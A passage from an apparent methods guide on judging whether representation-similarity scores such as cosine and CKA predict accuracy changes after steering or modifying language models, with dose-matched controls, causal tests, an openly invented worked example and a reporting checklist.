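| High | Unchanged | The intervention did little, or a shared offset hides the change and flips cancel | Centre with the unsteered mean; count flips and compare margins | Any effect on accuracy on this test is within the tolerance |
| High | Changed | The readout is sensitive to a small change, or large irrelevant features hide a big one | Recompute without the offset and dominant directions; insert parts of the change separately | The intervention affects answers in a way this score does not register |
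| Low | Unchanged | The readout ignores the change, later layers have adapted, or the test is too easy or too hard | Compare margins; for fine-tuning, insert the new activations into the original model | Accuracy on this test tolerates this change |
| Low | Changed | The intervention has a specific effect, or any disturbance of this size does damage | Compare with random vectors of equal dose; test unrelated abilities | The intervention changes both, and changes accuracy more than the controls do |

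Both mixed outcomes occur in trained networks. One example is the OLMo layer that Hinostroza and colleagues deleted, which barely changed the direction of the activations but was essential to the model's answers. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) erased concepts from the representations of image and text classifiers. Erasure could leave centred kernel alignment (CKA) high while accuracy fell substantially in the group of inputs where the classifier did worst. The paper's own method often changed the representations more but preserved more of the accuracy in that group. Measuring only overall accuracy could have hidden both of the paper's results.

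A second similarity measure can help explain a low score. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) computes centred cosine similarity alongside CKA for this reason. A low cosine with a CKA near 1 suggests that the activations have rotated together. Such a rotation can still make the answers wrong if the readout is frozen, so the two scores help identify the kind of change but not its effect on accuracy.

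"Unchanged" also applies only to the abilities a researcher tested. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four language models towards seven behaviours, using doses chosen to keep estimated losses on three tests of knowledge and reasoning within 3 points. At those doses, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. Each GSM8K score came from only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases, but the average loss is still large enough to be a reason not to generalise from the three tests.

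### When dose drives both measures

Researchers often steer a model at several doses and correlate similarity with accuracy. In the example below, the cosines come from the right-angle formula and the accuracies are invented.

| Dose | Cosine at the insertion layer | Accuracy, steering vector | Accuracy, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.981 | 79.0% | 79.2% |
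| 0.4 | 0.928 | 76.4% | 77.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.781 | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| 1.6 | 0.530 | 51.2% | 53.8% |

For the steering vector, Spearman's rho between cosine similarity and accuracy is 1. Five values have 120 possible orders, so the exact one-sided p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008. The random vector has the same rho and p-value. The test rejects the hypothesis that similarity and accuracy are unrelated, but we should already expect them to be correlated because raising the dose lowered both.

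Real models show the same dependence. In Raj's experiments, the loss in predicting ordinary text had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with the dose across different models and behaviours. Random directions can also change behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered a measure of social events in generated stories by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high strengths. The chosen direction still had a much larger effect, 18 to 34 points relative to the random one.

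Partial correlation cannot control for dose in the table above. The ranks of dose, cosine and accuracy determine one another exactly, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The researcher needs interventions that have the same dose but differ in some other way.

### Comparisons at equal dose

The multiplier in front of a steering vector is a poor measure of the size of an intervention. *Genesis Steering* (2026) built several refusal vectors for one model, with lengths from 2.8 to 5.9. An activation had to move a similar distance before the answer changed, whichever vector was used. The longer vectors needed smaller multipliers to cover that distance, so comparing multipliers would have made them look more efficient. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing methods by the length of the change divided by the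 length of the original activation.

Interventions can reasonably be matched on measures other than length. Aparin and Gaintseva compare steering methods at equal angles to the concept direction. Raj also scales random vectors until they disturb the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does. This tests more strictly whether the steering vector has a specific effect, because it rules out the explanation that the vector merely disrupts the model more. But it can require a longer random vector, which has a lower cosine at the insertion layer, so equal length is better for comparing similarity scores.

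Raj's steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answers by an average of 0.124 on new questions, while controls matched for length or disturbance had effects near zero. Another of Raj's controls rebuilt each steering vector after randomly swapping the positive and negative examples in about half the pairs, which may retain part of the original direction. If the activation differences have a pairwise cosine of 0.3, a one-standard-deviation imbalance in the swaps gives the control a cosine of about ±0.55 with their shared direction. Using more pairs does not reduce this overlap, because the shared part and the noise shrink together. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that a quarter of such controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering vector, and that the controls' effects were strongly correlated with that cosine (rho = 0.94). Swapping exactly half the pairs,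 as suggested earlier, avoids most of this overlap.

A relationship that looks strong can be much weaker when doses are equal. Raj steered models towards each of seven behaviours at a dose of 0.2 and measured the effect on the other six. Over 1,176 measurements, the cosine between two behaviours' vectors had a Spearman correlation of 0.29 with the effect of one on the other. Ignoring signs, the correlation was 0.04. Similar vectors therefore tended to shift answers in the same direction, but the size of the cosine barely predicted the size of the effect.

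A researcher can also hold the dose fixed and compare questions. For each question, they record the before-and-after cosine and the absolute change in the answer margin, then compute rho between the two across questions. Margin changes work better than flips because a flip also depends on how small the margin was before the intervention.

Pooling questions from several doses brings the confound back. Suppose there are four questions at each of two doses, and rho between similarity and lost margin is 0 within each dose. If every question at the higher dose has a lower similarity and a larger loss than every question at the lower dose, rho over all eight measurements can be -0.76. Even a single steering vector gives a larger dose to questions whose activations have smaller norms, so the researcher should scale the vector separately for each question.

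### From correlation to cause

Even if, at the same dose, the questions whose activations move furthest also lose the most margin, the movement that cosine similarity measures may not be what changes the answers.

For example, steering might change three activations by (1, 10), (2, 20) and (3, 30), and the frozen readout might use only the first coordinate. The length of the change then predicts the lost margin perfectly, even though 99% of its squared length lies in the second coordinate, which has no effect. An experiment that changed only the second coordinate would show that it has no effect, which no correlation over the original data could show.

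Reversing the steering vector is a simple first test, and *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) lists it among six evaluations for steering. When the steering vector s is at right angles to the activation, adding s or -s gives the same cosine similarity between the original and steered activations. If the two have opposite effects on the model's answers, the amount of rotation alone cannot explain those effects.

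To find the cause, a researcher can split the change into parts, insert each part into an otherwise untouched run, and remove each part from the altered run. If inserting one part reproduces the effect and removing it eliminates the effect, the evidence is much stronger than any correlation. Inserting the whole change is uninformative when the researcher steers only at the last token, because that token's activation at layer 20 then carries all of the change that reaches the answer. Copying this activation into another run of the same question must therefore reproduce the steered answer.

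Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering vectors from questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting, with the letters A, B and C standing for those answers. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. Under one reassignment, steering still raised the preference for the original letters by 3.0, compared with 4.6 before. But it lowered the preference for the intended meaning by 0.3, so in this case the vectors had mostly been steering the choice of letter.

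The part of each vector along the directions that most affect the letters' scores held only 15.4% of the squared length, but on its own it kept 96.3% of the effect on letters. A cosine would mostly have measured the rest of the vector. The result varied by task, since on another dataset steering followed the meaning more than the letters.

Even when a test of this kind succeeds, other directions may have the same effect. Bhalla and colleagues compared methods that steer towards the same topic, such as yoga. Some moved the activations in directions nearly perpendicular to each other, yet all of them could succeed.

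### A worked experiment with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether adding the corrigibility vector damages Llama 2 7B Chat's knowledge. They add it at layer 13, at the last token only, and scale it to a dose of 0.3 for each question. They chose the layer and dose using other data, and they test the model on 500 new four-option questions from MMLU. All results below are invented.

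The raw data for one question are the scores of its four answers, which the researcher converts to probabilities:

| Answer | Score without steering | Score with steering | Probability without | Probability with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| C (correct) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| D | -0.3 | -0.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The margin falls from 2.0 - 1.2 = 0.8 to 1.6 - 1.9 = -0.3, so the model now answers this question incorrectly. The total variation is 0.22.

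The researcher repeats this for all 500 questions, for the reversed vector, and for 99 random vectors at the same dose. They also compare activations at layer 20, using Euclidean distances for the dissimilarity matrices.

| Measure | Corrigibility vector | Reversed vector | Range of 99 random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before-and-after cosine | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Rho between dissimilarity matrices | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
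| Average total variation | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.10 |
| Average change in margin | -0.35 | 0.02 | -0.12 to 0.05 |
| Questions lost | 45 | 22 | 14 to 24 |
| Questions gained | 21 | 20 | 11 to 22 |
| Change in accuracy, in points | -4.8 | -0.4 | -1.8 to 1.0 |

Unrelated questions have an average cosine of 0.70 at layer 20, so 0.93 is about three quarters of the way from unrelated to identical. Both the cosine of 0.93 and the rho of 0.94 are ordinary for a disturbance of this size, so neither measure distinguishes the corrigibility vector from a random one.

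Accuracy, by contrast, falls from 48.0% to 43.2%. The paired test gives z = 24/√66 = 2.95, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 8.0 points. None of the 99 random vectors causes as large a fall, which gives p = 0.01. The reversed vector has the same cosine but causes almost no fall in accuracy.

At this dose, rho between the cosine distance and the size of the margin change is 0.06 across the 500 questions (95% interval -0.03 to 0.15). Questions whose activations turned further did not have noticeably larger changes in margin.

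Two further experiments test why accuracy falls. In the first, the researcher shuffles the order of the options, and accuracy still falls by 4.4 points, so a preference for one letter does not explain the loss. In the second, the researcher uses separate questions to find the directions at layer 20 that most affect the differences between the answer scores. The part of the representation's change that lies along these directions accounts for 8% of the change's squared length. Inserting only this part lowers accuracy by 4.4 points, while inserting only the rest lowers it by 0.6 points.

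The researcher could write:

At a dose of 0.3, the corrigibility vector lowered accuracy on 500 MMLU questions by 4.8 points (95% interval 1.6 to 8.0), more than any of 99 random vectors did at the same dose. Cosine similarity and rho at layer 20 did not distinguish it from those vectors. Most of the drop in accuracy came from a small part of the change the vector made at that layer, along directions that strongly affect the answer scores.

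The results do not support the claim that steering "preserved the representation", even though the cosine was 0.93 and rho was 0.94. They also do not show that corrigibility and knowledge share a direction in the model, because the damaging part of the vector may be unrelated to corrigibility.

### What to report

Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original. None stated a numerical tolerance in advance, and none released the answers to individual questions on the tests behind the claim. Singh asks for both, along with a paired test, the share of flips, and the number of questions used and needed. A study that also reports similarity scores should include:

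- what it compared, at which layer and token position, with which distance measure and which mean subtracted, if any
- the dose relative to the length of the activations, and how much it varied between inputs
- the similarity scores of unrelated inputs, repeated measurements and random interventions of equal dose
- the numbers of questions lost and gained, with a confidence interval for the change in accuracy
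- the changes in answer margin for individual questions, and any tests of unrelated abilities
- which data it used to choose the layer and dose, and which to test them
- any experiment that changed the supposed cause on its own
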